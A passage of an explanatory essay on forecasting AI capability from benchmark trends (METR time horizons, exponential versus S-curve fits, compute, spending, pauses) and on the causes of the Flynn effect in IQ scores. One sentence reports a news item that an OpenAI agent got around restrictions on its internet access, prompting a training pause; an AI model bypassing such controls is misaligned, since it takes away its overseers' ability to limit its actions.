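output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

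If both inputs start at 1 and AI's contribution rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited contribution from AI would raise it by 26% if human effort stayed the same. But if AI also took over the reviewing, this limit would no longer apply. The 30% increase in releases is therefore a poor guide to the effect of later systems that can do more of the process.

Use has not risen to match. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, though it changed little on one marketplace. Total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where AI could be having a larger effect.

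The trial found slower work and this study found much more code, but both can be right. The trial measured time on tasks developers had already chosen, while Demirer and colleagues counted everything developers produced, including work they might not have attempted without AI. A forecaster therefore has to decide which outcome matters before using a benchmark to predict it.

### Rating AI on scales of human ability

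The OECD's AI Capability Indicators are designed to describe AI without depending on a single benchmark. More than 50 experts helped develop them over five years. They cover nine abilities, including language, creativity, social interaction and physical skills such as handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, with full human equivalence at the top. A system reaches a level only if it accurately and consistently performs the tasks described at that level.

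The OECD placed current systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but it finalised those ratings in November 2024, before the developers in METR's first trial had begun their tasks. It planned to update the ratings in early 2026 to reflect newer systems. A forecaster shouldn't treat the 2024 ratings as a description of AI in late 2026.

The five levels also give only a ranking, so the steps between them may differ in size. Going from level 2 to level 3 may take a much smaller improvement than going from 4 to 5, so a system that gains one level in two years won't necessarily gain another in the next two. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes the OECD's later AI Exposure Measure, which calculates the gap between these ratings and what occupations require. A two-level gap doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Closing it also doesn't show that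 an employer could replace the worker, because a job requires several abilities, often in combination.

"Human equivalence" depends on which humans serve as the baseline. A system can beat the average adult and still be far behind a specialist. The average also changes over time. By Flynn's figures, American children gained almost 18 IQ points on the Wechsler test between 1947 and 2002. A machine that matched the average child of 1947 would score about 82 on the 2002 norms for the same performance.

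Time horizons also depend on who was tested. If METR had timed developers who already knew the code, many human times would have been shorter, and so would the time horizons, while timing beginners would have lengthened both. The trend could still be the same if the choice of people changed all the task lengths by the same factor. But the relevant baseline for forecasting when AI will save a company time is the company's own staff.

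Developers' reluctance to work without AI could make new human baselines harder to collect. METR would need skilled people to spend days on long tasks without tools they now use for most of their work. If it let them use AI, the human times would get shorter as AI improved, so the unit of measurement would change along with the systems it is supposed to measure. If it paid only people willing to work without AI, they might be unusually good at working unaided or unusually bad at using AI. A baseline should therefore record who took part, how experienced they were and which tools they could use.

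## Why the same past trend allows different futures

A trend indicator can be a weak basis for a long forecast even if it keeps the same scale over time, covers the right people or systems, and predicts performance outside the test. The forecaster also has to judge whether the growth will continue, and past values alone are often not enough to tell.

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of one hour today, after about six doublings in two years. At least three processes could have produced this record. The time horizon may double every four months without limit. It may follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then leveling off at 10 hours. Or progress may speed up further progress, so that each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

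| Process | 2 years ago | 1 year ago | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.9 min | 7.5 min | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| S-curve | 1.0 min | 8.2 min | 1 hour | 4.7 hours | 8.8 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Shrinking doubling time | 0.9 min | 6.4 min | 1 hour | 15 hours | 420 hours | 37,000 hours |

A year ago, the three curves had values between 6.4 and 8.2 minutes. METR's estimate for a single strong model can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so measurements that imprecise could not have distinguished the curves. Three years from now, the highest value is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

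Several different processes can produce the same past trend and then lead to different futures, so nobody can tell from the trend alone which process is at work. That requires outside evidence about what drives the growth and what could stop it.

Every past trend is logically compatible with different futures, so logic alone would rule out all forecasts, even of tomorrow's tide. In practice, this matters only when several processes are plausible and they diverge within the forecast period. For AI, both conditions seem to hold within a year or two.

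### Regularities without causes

Economists argued in the 1940s over whether a past pattern can be relied on without a theory of its causes. In *Measurement Without Theory*, Koopmans (1947) reviewed a book by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who had measured business cycles in great detail with almost no economic theory. Koopmans granted that such work can succeed, since Kepler found regularities in the planets' orbits long before Newton explained them. But he called an economic regularity that nobody has traced to its causes "an instrument of unknown reliability", because habits, technology and policy all change.

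Koopmans also considered the argument that a regularity will last as long as the behaviour behind it. He replied that one pattern of behaviour may be fairly stable, but that assuming the same of a whole system is much riskier. If a trend depends on five conditions, and each has an independent 95% chance of lasting ten years, the chance that all five last is 77%. A forecaster who doesn't know the conditions can't make this calculation.

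Burns and Mitchell assumed that one basic cycle lay behind many economic series. Koopmans compared this cycle to the psychologist Charles Spearman's single mental factor, now called *g*. He thought a single cycle might be a good first approximation, but one based on observing many series without reference to how people behave.

The review set off a public debate in 1949 between Koopmans and the economist Rutledge Vining, as Hongo describes in *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)*, a Japanese translation with commentary.

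The economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain this problem. Test drives on a flat, dry road can establish an accurate relation between how far the driver presses the pedal and how fast the car goes. A driver can use that relation to hold a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail if any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations also hold. The laws of friction have much more autonomy, because they describe one part of the mechanism correctly even when other parts change.

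AI systems improve because companies use more chips, better methods and more money, not because time passes. A chart of time horizons against release dates therefore stays straight only while these inputs together keep growing at the same pace.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation can also change because people respond to the policy that relies on it. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In the Phillips curve, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might accept more inflation to create jobs. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The old data were correct, but they came from a time when people had different expectations.

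Forecasts of AI can similarly affect what they predict. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart presumably convinced many people that investments in AI would bring returns, and that it also helped advocates of a slowdown, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. More investment would speed up the trend and a slowdown would make it less steep, so a forecaster can't assume that the trend would have been the same without the chart.

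### The record of simple extrapolation

The strongest objection to this argument is that simple extrapolation often forecasts better than models built on causes. If theory made forecasts worse, Koopmans's advice to use theory would be bad.

In forecasting competitions, sophisticated methods can be only slightly more accurate than simple ones. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series, most of them economic or demographic. The methods forecast the yearly series six years ahead. The winner combined a smoothing formula with a neural network and had an average error of 11.4%. An average of three simple smoothing formulas had an error of 12.6%, and assuming no change apart from the usual seasonal pattern gave an error of 13.6%.

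All these methods extrapolated, so the competition provides little evidence about causal models. Two other studies tested those more directly. In *The tourism forecasting competition* (2011), Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues found that extrapolation predicted tourism better than models with explanatory variables, over horizons of up to four years. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Meese and Rogoff found that economic models predicted exchange rates no better than a forecast of no change over horizons of up to a year, even though they had given the models the true future values of their explanatory variables.

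Technology is closer to the present question. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law instead has them fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies by forecasting later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. The square root of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead, so each further year added more error than the one before.

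The two laws did about equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = a × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. In that case, past costs can't show whether time or production is the better predictor.

Moore's law and Wright's law can fit the same past costs but lead to different forecasts if annual production stops growing. Suppose cumulative production has doubled every two years, each doubling has cut costs by 20%, and annual production then stays level for a decade. Moore's law predicts that costs will fall a further 67% over that decade, while Wright's law predicts 38%. A buyer who expects demand to level off needs to know which law better describes why costs fall.

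### How far ahead extrapolation can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, went on to ask how large the errors of extrapolation should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year adds a constant trend and a random shock. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the error after τ years has a variance of roughly

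K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Forecast errors come from future shocks and from error in the estimated trend. The trend error compounds, and it becomes the larger source once the forecast extends further ahead than the record extends back. With six years of data and yearly shocks of 0.15 on the natural logarithm, the typical error is a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.6 after five and 4 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond fitted a fuller version of this model to 53 technologies and found that it described past forecast errors well.

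Koopmans objected that the reliability of a regularity is unknown if its causes have not been traced. Dozens of comparable series offer a serious answer, because forecasters can use them to measure that reliability. Someone forecasting the price of solar panels can look up how large the same method's errors were for other technologies. Those errors include the effects of any structural breaks the technologies went through.

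The formula is less helpful for forecasting AI capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that few AI forecasts have resolved, which leaves little evidence of how accurate the forecasting methods are. Cost is also a different measure from the length of task a system can complete, and technologies with long cost records tend to be those that succeeded. The formula assumes that the trend and the size of the shocks stay the same, so it accounts for random setbacks but not for the loss of something that was driving the trend.

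Extrapolation should do best when the forecast period is short compared with the record, when no driver is near a known limit, and when extrapolation has worked for similar series. The competitions mostly tested horizons of months to a few years, which fits this description. A causal model that includes the wrong causes, or estimates their effects badly, adds its own errors, which explains why such models have failed. A forecaster without a tested causal model should therefore probably start from the trend, and use what is known about causes to decide how far to extend it and what would justify abandoning it.

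### An exponential and an S-curve through the same points

An exponential fits METR's time horizons very well, with an R² of 0.98 and a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a line through METR's 80% time horizons for ten models to the end of 2030. The data end in November 2025, so the five-year forecast is based on less than seven years of data.

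The choice of models also matters. Of the 32 models in METR's data, the ten used are those with "gpt" in their names. They include five versions of GPT-4 but not OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Suppose, as a guess, that yearly growth in the time horizon typically differs from its average by one doubling. With seven years of data, a five-year forecast would have a typical error of almost three doublings, or a factor of nearly eight in either direction.

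The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the years included. Ho and colleagues note that METR saw a possible change in the doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, and METR's own figure of January 2026 was 89 days since 2024. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours, these rates lead to very different places after five years:

| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Resulting time horizon, at 2,000 working hours a year |
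|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 380-fold | about 2 working years |
| 4 months | 33,000-fold | about 200 working years |
| 89 days | 1.5-million-fold | about 9,000 working years |

The last two figures are longer than any person's career. They may say more about the limits of the unit than about AI.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data instead. They used the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their formula was

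h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon and σ is the S-shaped function from the item-response models. The curve's inflection point, at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but had put the inflection far in the future.

METR's exponential and this S-curve differ partly in how their fits weight errors. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 10% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error of the time horizons themselves. A 10% error on a time horizon of 150 minutes is 15 minutes, which adds 225 when squared, while a 100% error on a time horizon of 4 minutes adds only 16. The few strongest models therefore largely determine the S-curve, and their time horizons rose roughly in a straight line from late 2024.

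By this measure, the S-curve had less than a tenth of the exponential's error (27 against 340). Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR had fitted its curve to a different target. They also tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

### How the S-curve fared

An S-curve that has passed its inflection point implies a ceiling γ of exactly twice its value at that point. The expression in brackets is zero there, and σ(0) = ½, so h = γ/2.

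Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but METR's results give a rough upper limit. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 138 minutes on METR's task suite at the time. If the curve passes close to that value in August, it was lower in June, and the ceiling must be less than about twice GPT-5's value, or 276 minutes (4.6 hours).

METR later estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates use the newer task suite, which raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Starting from GPT-5 and applying Costa's slope of 1.206 between the two suites converts 12 hours to about 6.3 hours on the old suite, and 16 hours to about 8. The conversion is rough because the slope is based on seven systems and the time horizons have wide intervals, but both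 values are well above 4.6 hours.

This S-curve therefore looked wrong within months of its publication. The seven-month exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5, it implies 4.2 hours for February 2026, compared with 6.3. The new results count against an inflection in June 2025, but an S-curve with a later inflection and a higher ceiling would fit them.

Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why each doubling of human working time should remain an equal step in difficulty for tasks much longer than the roughly 30 hours the suite covers. If difficulty rose steeply beyond that point, the time horizon would level off even though AI systems kept improving at the same rate, and if difficulty hardly rose, it would increase sharply. A straight-line model would not show either change.

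### When S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues' second model is about causes, which makes it more interesting than the first. It splits capability into what a base model can do and what training in step-by-step reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term counts only for models trained to reason. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for the base term and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it was probably also too low for early 2026. After July, the forecast levelled off.

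They also prove a theorem about multiplying S-curves. Take k technologies with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2, and let overall capability be the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before time 0, all the S-curves are in their early phase, and the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it is approximately

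f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection, it stays between ¼ and 1, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

In the middle phase, the growth rate (the slope of the logarithm) is k − x/α, which falls steadily because each technology stops contributing as it matures. With three technologies and α = 4, the product grows about 81,000-fold in the four time units before the first inflection, then 2,900-fold, 56-fold and 2-fold in the next three periods of the same length. Growth clearly slows over the whole period, but someone who saw only a short stretch could mistake it for exponential growth.

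Growth can stay close to exponential if new technologies keep arriving. Suppose a new one appears every two years and eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. The time horizon will then double every 7.2 months on average, much like METR's series since 2019. If the technologies' S-curves overlap enough, the record will look almost straight on a logarithmic chart. Growth will stop soon after the last technology matures, but because a technology has no effect before it appears, the chart cannot show whether another is coming.

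The assumption that technologies multiply is plausible for reasoning, which is only useful with a strong base model, but Ge and colleagues say the assumption needs much more testing. They present their model as an alternative to the exponential and leave others to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. The two forecasts differ mainly on that question, which can't be answered from METR's data.

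### What drives AI progress

Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws have real predictive value. Scaling laws are regular relations between the computing power used to train a model and the model's performance. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, with researchers directing and checking the work, so their list of predictors is worth checking against data.

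Ho and colleagues estimated the effects of two drivers with a simple equation:

C = k × log(training compute) + b

Here C is capability on their scale, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, which adds about 0.3 units a year even if compute use doesn't grow.

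The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, so by subtraction about 0.25 units came from extra compute. That would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. If compute stopped growing but the other 0.3 units a year continued, time horizons would double every seven or eight months instead of every four, by Ho and colleagues' conversion. Over three years, they would grow about 28-fold instead of 440-fold.

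Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain, though, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year. Their range for yearly progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which corresponds to a doubling time of 22 months at the low end and 4.5 months at the high end. They also assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale. The calculation treats algorithms as independent of compute, but researchers need compute to test new ones, so a freeze might slow algorithmic progress too.

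Reasoning training is harder to separate from the rest. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend and found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast that extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

But the timing doesn't fit exactly, because OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Reasoning probably contributed to the faster growth, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

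Spending is easier to measure, because companies publish their accounts. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at $410 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI, and the plans for 2026 can change. But five more years of 77% growth would bring the total to about $12.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current world output, so growth will almost certainly slow well before then. Capability could still advance at the same pace if chips or algorithms improved faster, so the slowdown in spending is much easier to predict than its effect on capability.

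AI's contribution to AI research could speed up progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

If AI did a share s of the research work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is only 1.35 for a share of 26%, but 2 for 50% and 10 for 90%. A steady rise in the share could therefore bring little acceleration for years and then a great deal within a short time. The formula underestimates the speedup if AI also helps with the work that people lead, and overestimates it if experiments have to wait for scarce chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times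 as fast as before October 2025 suggests some acceleration, but it doesn't show how much of it came from AI doing research.

### Possible structural breaks

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning for models that the company meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

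A pause doesn't necessarily change the growth rate afterwards. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week delay leaves them about 8% below the old trend, and a six-month delay leaves them at about a third of it. If growth then resumes at the old rate, they stay at the same fraction of the old trend. Permanent safety checks that stretched the doubling time from four months to six would have a much larger effect, since after three years time horizons would be only an eighth of what the old trend implied.

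A pause at one company may not show up in a trend that tracks only the best models, since a competitor can release the next one. We know when OpenAI paused, but we can still only guess how the pauses affected the frontier.

Electricity is a slower constraint. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2, the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power capacity doubled every year, it would reach 30 gigawatts after five years, about 6% of average electricity use in the United States. Building that much supply in one place would be very hard. But companies can spread training over several sites and buy more efficient chips, so limited power would probably slow the trend gradually.

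Forecasters can measure the capacity of existing sites and can identify planned ones years in advance from evidence such as permits and grid connections. Power is therefore one of the few drivers for which they could see a slowdown coming before it appears in benchmark scores. By contrast, outsiders may learn of a new training method only when a model that uses it comes out, as they did with o1-preview.

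## What moved human test scores up and down

Hegelund and colleagues list proposed explanations of the Flynn effect, including education, nutrition, family size, blood lead and infectious disease. A national trend is poor evidence for choosing between them, because most of these factors moved steadily in one direction during the twentieth century. Anything that rises for decades, such as the number of televisions, will correlate strongly with rising test scores, whether or not it affects them.

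Better evidence comes from causes that reached some people earlier than others. If one district extends schooling in 1960 and its neighbour in 1965, scores should rise first in one and then in the other. Researchers can subtract the change in the neighbouring district, where people had the same television programmes and much the same diet. What remains is an estimate of the effect on the people reached, which they can convert into a contribution to the national average:

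contribution = effect per person reached × change in the share of people reached

Suppose a cause raises the score of each person it reaches by 10 points, and the share of the population it reaches grows from 20% to 95%. That growth adds 7.5 points to the national average, and reaching everyone else would add only another 0.5. A cause can therefore raise the average for decades and then stop raising it, even though it still benefits everyone it has reached.

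### Norwegian brothers

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers who took the Norwegian army's test in different years. The logic is easiest to see if a man's score has four parts:

score = family level + birth-order effect + birth-year effect + chance

Subtracting one brother's score from the other's cancels the family level, which is the same for both. This also removes the influence of their parents' genes, their parents' social class and everything else the brothers share.

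Suppose the national average falls by 3 points in ten years because low-scoring parents are having a growing share of the children. Two full brothers born ten years apart should then have the same expected score, apart from any effect of birth order, because both inherit from the same parents. If changes in schools or habits caused the fall instead, the younger brother should score 3 points lower on average.

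A younger brother is later in both birth order and birth year, so researchers also have to separate these two effects. They can do this because the age gap varies between pairs of brothers. If being second-born lowers a score by 2 points and each later birth year lowers it by 0.3, a brother two years younger scores 2.6 points lower than his older brother, and one eight years younger scores 4.4 points lower. Dividing the 1.8-point difference by the six extra years gives the yearly effect of 0.3. This works as long as the age gap has no effect of its own.

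Bratsberg and Rogeberg used data on the vast majority of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Among first-born sons, average scores rose until the 1975 birth cohort and then fell. The researchers concluded that score differences between brothers could fully reproduce the rise, the turning point and the fall.

In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg (2019) explains that a simple comparison, which allowed only for birth order and birth year, showed a much smaller decline among brothers than across families. The two trends coincided after he and Rogeberg turned to families whose first two children were boys and made three adjustments. They allowed for the tendency of a very high scorer's brother to be closer to average, for changes over time in the gap between first- and second-born sons, and for missing scores. More men lacked a score towards the end of the period, and these men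 tended to have low-scoring brothers. The adjustments are reasonable, but the word "fully" depends on them. The simple comparison already showed the same direction, a rise followed by a fall.

This is strong evidence against explanations based on a changing mix of families, whether from immigration or differences in fertility. It doesn't identify the environmental cause, because anything that changed between one brother's youth and the other's could be responsible, including the test. If a word on the test had gone out of use, the younger brother would be less likely to know it, so the loss of invariance that Nordmo and colleagues found in the army's scores could produce the same pattern. The comparison also leaves out men born before 1962, who account for much of the Norwegian rise.

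### How a small cause could have a large effect

The Flynn effect used to be hard to explain by environment, because studies of twins and other relatives suggest that genes account for most of the variation in adult IQ. Arthur Jensen, who was arguing about the gap between black and white Americans, put the share at 75%. If the environment accounts for the other 25% of the variance, its effects have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. A generation that gained 20 points would then need an environment 2.7 standard deviations better than its parents' average, a level that only about 4 in 1,000 of the parents had. That seems impossible, but genes change far too slowly to explain such a gain either.

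Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, offered a solution in which people's environments depend on their abilities. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, Flynn and Dickens (2001) gave basketball as an example. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, practises more, makes the school team and gets professional coaching. An identical twin raised in another home would probably do the same. A twin study would then count the effects of the practice and coaching as genetic.

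The model can be simplified to two equations, with everything measured in IQ points above or below the original average:

IQ this year = genes + environment this year

environment this year = b × own IQ last year + c × average IQ last year + outside influence

Here "genes" means only the direct contribution of genes. The number b is how much a person's ability improves their own environment, for example by getting them into a more demanding class. The number c is the effect of other people's ability, since cleverer colleagues and friends expect more. Dickens and Flynn call this second feedback the social multiplier.

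Suppose b is 0.5. A permanent advantage of 4 points, such as a genetic one, grows to 4 + 2 + 1 + ... = 8 points. A 4-point advantage that lasts only one year shrinks to 2 points the next year and 1 the year after. Flynn and Dickens use this to explain why the gains from enrichment programmes fade after children leave them.

The feedback also makes genes look more powerful than they are. It multiplies the variance from genes by 1/(1 − b)², which is 4. If outside influences change at random every year, it multiplies their variance by only 1/(1 − b²), or about 1.3. If genes and outside influences start with equal variance, genes therefore end up accounting for 75% of the total and outside influences for 25%, which matches Jensen's figure.

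A change that affects a whole generation is permanent and also raises the average IQ of the people around everyone. With c at 0.3, an outside improvement of 4 points has this effect:

rise in average IQ = 4 / (1 − b − c) = 4 / 0.2 = 20

In this example, the average rises by 4 points in the first year, a further 3.2 in the second and 2.6 in the third, and eventually by 20 in total. The improvement no longer has to be extraordinary, because outside influences have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so more than a quarter of the older generation already had an advantage of at least 4 points in any given year.

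The multiplier depends heavily on b and c, which are hard to measure. The same improvement raises the average by 10 points if they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8, and by 40 points if they add up to 0.9. Comparing people within one country gives little information about c, because they all live with roughly the same national average.

### Objections to the model

The psychologist John Loehlin objected that the equations leave out memory. Education Week (2002) gives his example of a child who learns to ride a bicycle at 5 and doesn't ride again until 20. In the model, the 20-year-old would have to relearn how. Dickens and Flynn answered that IQ is not persistent enough to cause the problems Loehlin described.

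Two other critics, Rowe and Rodgers, argued that if people's environments had come to match their abilities more closely, the spread of IQs should have grown. In the example above, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the standard deviation from 15 to about 18. This is a good objection to any version that attributes the Flynn effect to a rising b. Dickens and Flynn replied that the match had not become much closer. In their account, the outside influence changes and b can stay the same.

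Michael Mingroni raised several further objections in 2007, including that it is circular to say that average IQ raises individual IQ, which raises average IQ. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn*, Dickens (2009) replies that scientists routinely use simultaneous equations to describe causes that act on each other. That seems right, and the example shows that the process settles at a definite value as long as b and c add up to less than 1.

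Mingroni's own explanation was heterosis, or hybrid vigour, in which children benefit when their parents come from more genetically different populations. He pointed out that height, head size and short-sightedness had also increased, which suggests a common cause, and that a social multiplier for intelligence can't explain why people grew taller. Dickens calls this the "best argument that critics have made". He answers that Americans stopped growing taller around 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising, and that in Norway the tallest gained most in height but the lowest scorers gained most in IQ. He also thinks the effects of heterosis are far too small to explain the rise in scores. The comparison of Norwegian brothers is further evidence against heterosis, at least for men born since 1962, because full brothers have the same parents and should benefit from it equally.

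The model's main limitation for forecasting is that it doesn't specify what started the rise, so a forecaster still has to know which outside influences are changing. Flynn and Dickens tentatively suggest schooling, nutrition and disease control up to about 1950, followed by smaller families and more demanding work and leisure. The feedback can also amplify declines. With the values above, a lasting loss of 1 point from outside influences would eventually lower the average by 5 points.

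### What a year of schooling adds

Schooling is the best-measured cause. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, Brinch and Galloway used a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities introduced it at different times between 1955 and 1972. Brinch and Galloway took the army test scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958 and compared the change in municipalities that had just introduced the reform with the change over the same years in those that had not.

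The reform raised the average score by 0.6 IQ points. It added two years of compulsory school, but many pupils had already been staying on voluntarily, so average schooling rose by only 0.16 years. Dividing 0.60 by 0.16 gives 3.7 points for each additional year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 5.5. Simply comparing men with more and less schooling gives 5.1 points a year, which is too high because abler pupils tend to stay longer.

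The estimate of 0.6 is fairly robust. Brinch and Galloway pretended the reform had come two years earlier or later than it did, and found no significant effect of these imaginary reforms. When they included the last pupils before the reform, some of whom it had already affected, the estimate fell to 0.4. When they allowed each municipality its own trend, it rose to between 0.8 and 1.0.

The figure of 3.7 points a year also depends on the reform having worked only by lengthening schooling. But the reform standardised the curriculum too, which might have helped pupils who would have stayed on anyway. If better teaching accounted for 0.2 of the 0.6 points, the effect of an additional year would be 2.5 points.

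Brinch and Galloway attribute over a third of the Flynn effect in these cohorts, a total rise of about 1.6 points, to the reform. That share is probably a little too high, because about a quarter of the men lived in municipalities that introduced the reform too early or too late to affect the change between the 1950 and 1958 cohorts. If the reform added 0.6 points among the other three-quarters, it added about 0.45 points nationally, or 28% of the rise. That is still a large share for a single policy, but the gain could not be repeated once every municipality had nine years of compulsory schooling.

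Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with over 600,000 people. The effect of an additional year depended on how the original researchers had tried to isolate it:

| Comparison | IQ points per year |
|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education but similar earlier test scores | 1.2 |
| People before and after a change in compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
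| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The highest estimate is the least useful for explaining a trend among adults because it comes from children tested at about age 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed such gains into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered material taught in school, and the effect was larger on those tests (6.2 points) than on the others (3.8 points).

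The lowest estimate may still be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* describes a weakness in studies that adjust for an earlier score. Suppose future graduates average 110 at age 16, other pupils average 100, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Among pupils who score exactly 110, the future graduates have a true average of 110, while the others have a true average of 108 because luck raised their scores slightly. Three years of university would then appear to add 2 points, or about 0.7 a year, even if it added nothing.

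Changes in compulsory schooling avoid that problem and give the most relevant estimate. The benefits also seem to last, since the effect was no smaller among people tested in their seventies than among 18-year-olds. But these changes affect only pupils who would otherwise have left early. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that later years may add less because learning levels off, older students benefit less, or people who would otherwise be at university have jobs that exercise their minds just as much. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up over many years.

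If schooling was the main cause, it is also hard to explain why scores rose much less in arithmetic and vocabulary than on abstract problems, though schools may have taught abstract thinking indirectly. Compulsory schooling laws did raise fluid scores by 2.3 points for each extra year of school and crystallised scores by only 1.0, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Iodine and lead

Iodine deficiency during pregnancy and infancy can permanently damage the brain. *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (Feyrer, Politi and Weil, 2017) compares men born before and after iodised salt was introduced in the United States in 1924, in both iodine-poor and iodine-rich areas. The salt spread quickly, but it could help only where soil and water contained little iodine. The paper identifies those areas from rates of goitre, a swelling of the neck caused by iodine deficiency,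 among First World War recruits.

One study of army recruits estimated that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. This is about 3.5 points averaged over everyone, or roughly a decade of the Flynn effect. The estimate is indirect because the researchers didn't have the men's test scores, and inferred them from whether the army had assigned each man to the air forces, which took recruits with higher scores. Even if the figure is accurate, the gain could not be repeated once nearly every household used iodised salt, and a country with plenty of iodine in its diet would never have had it.

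Evidence on lead comes mainly from studies that followed children over several years. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) pooled seven such studies with 1,333 children. After adjustment for differences such as the mother's IQ and the quality of the home, children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 7 IQ points lower than those with 2.4. About 4 of those points were lost between 2.4 and 10 micrograms, so the harm per microgram was greatest at low levels. The studies were observational, and the adjustments may have missed something, but experiments on animals also show that lead harms the brain.

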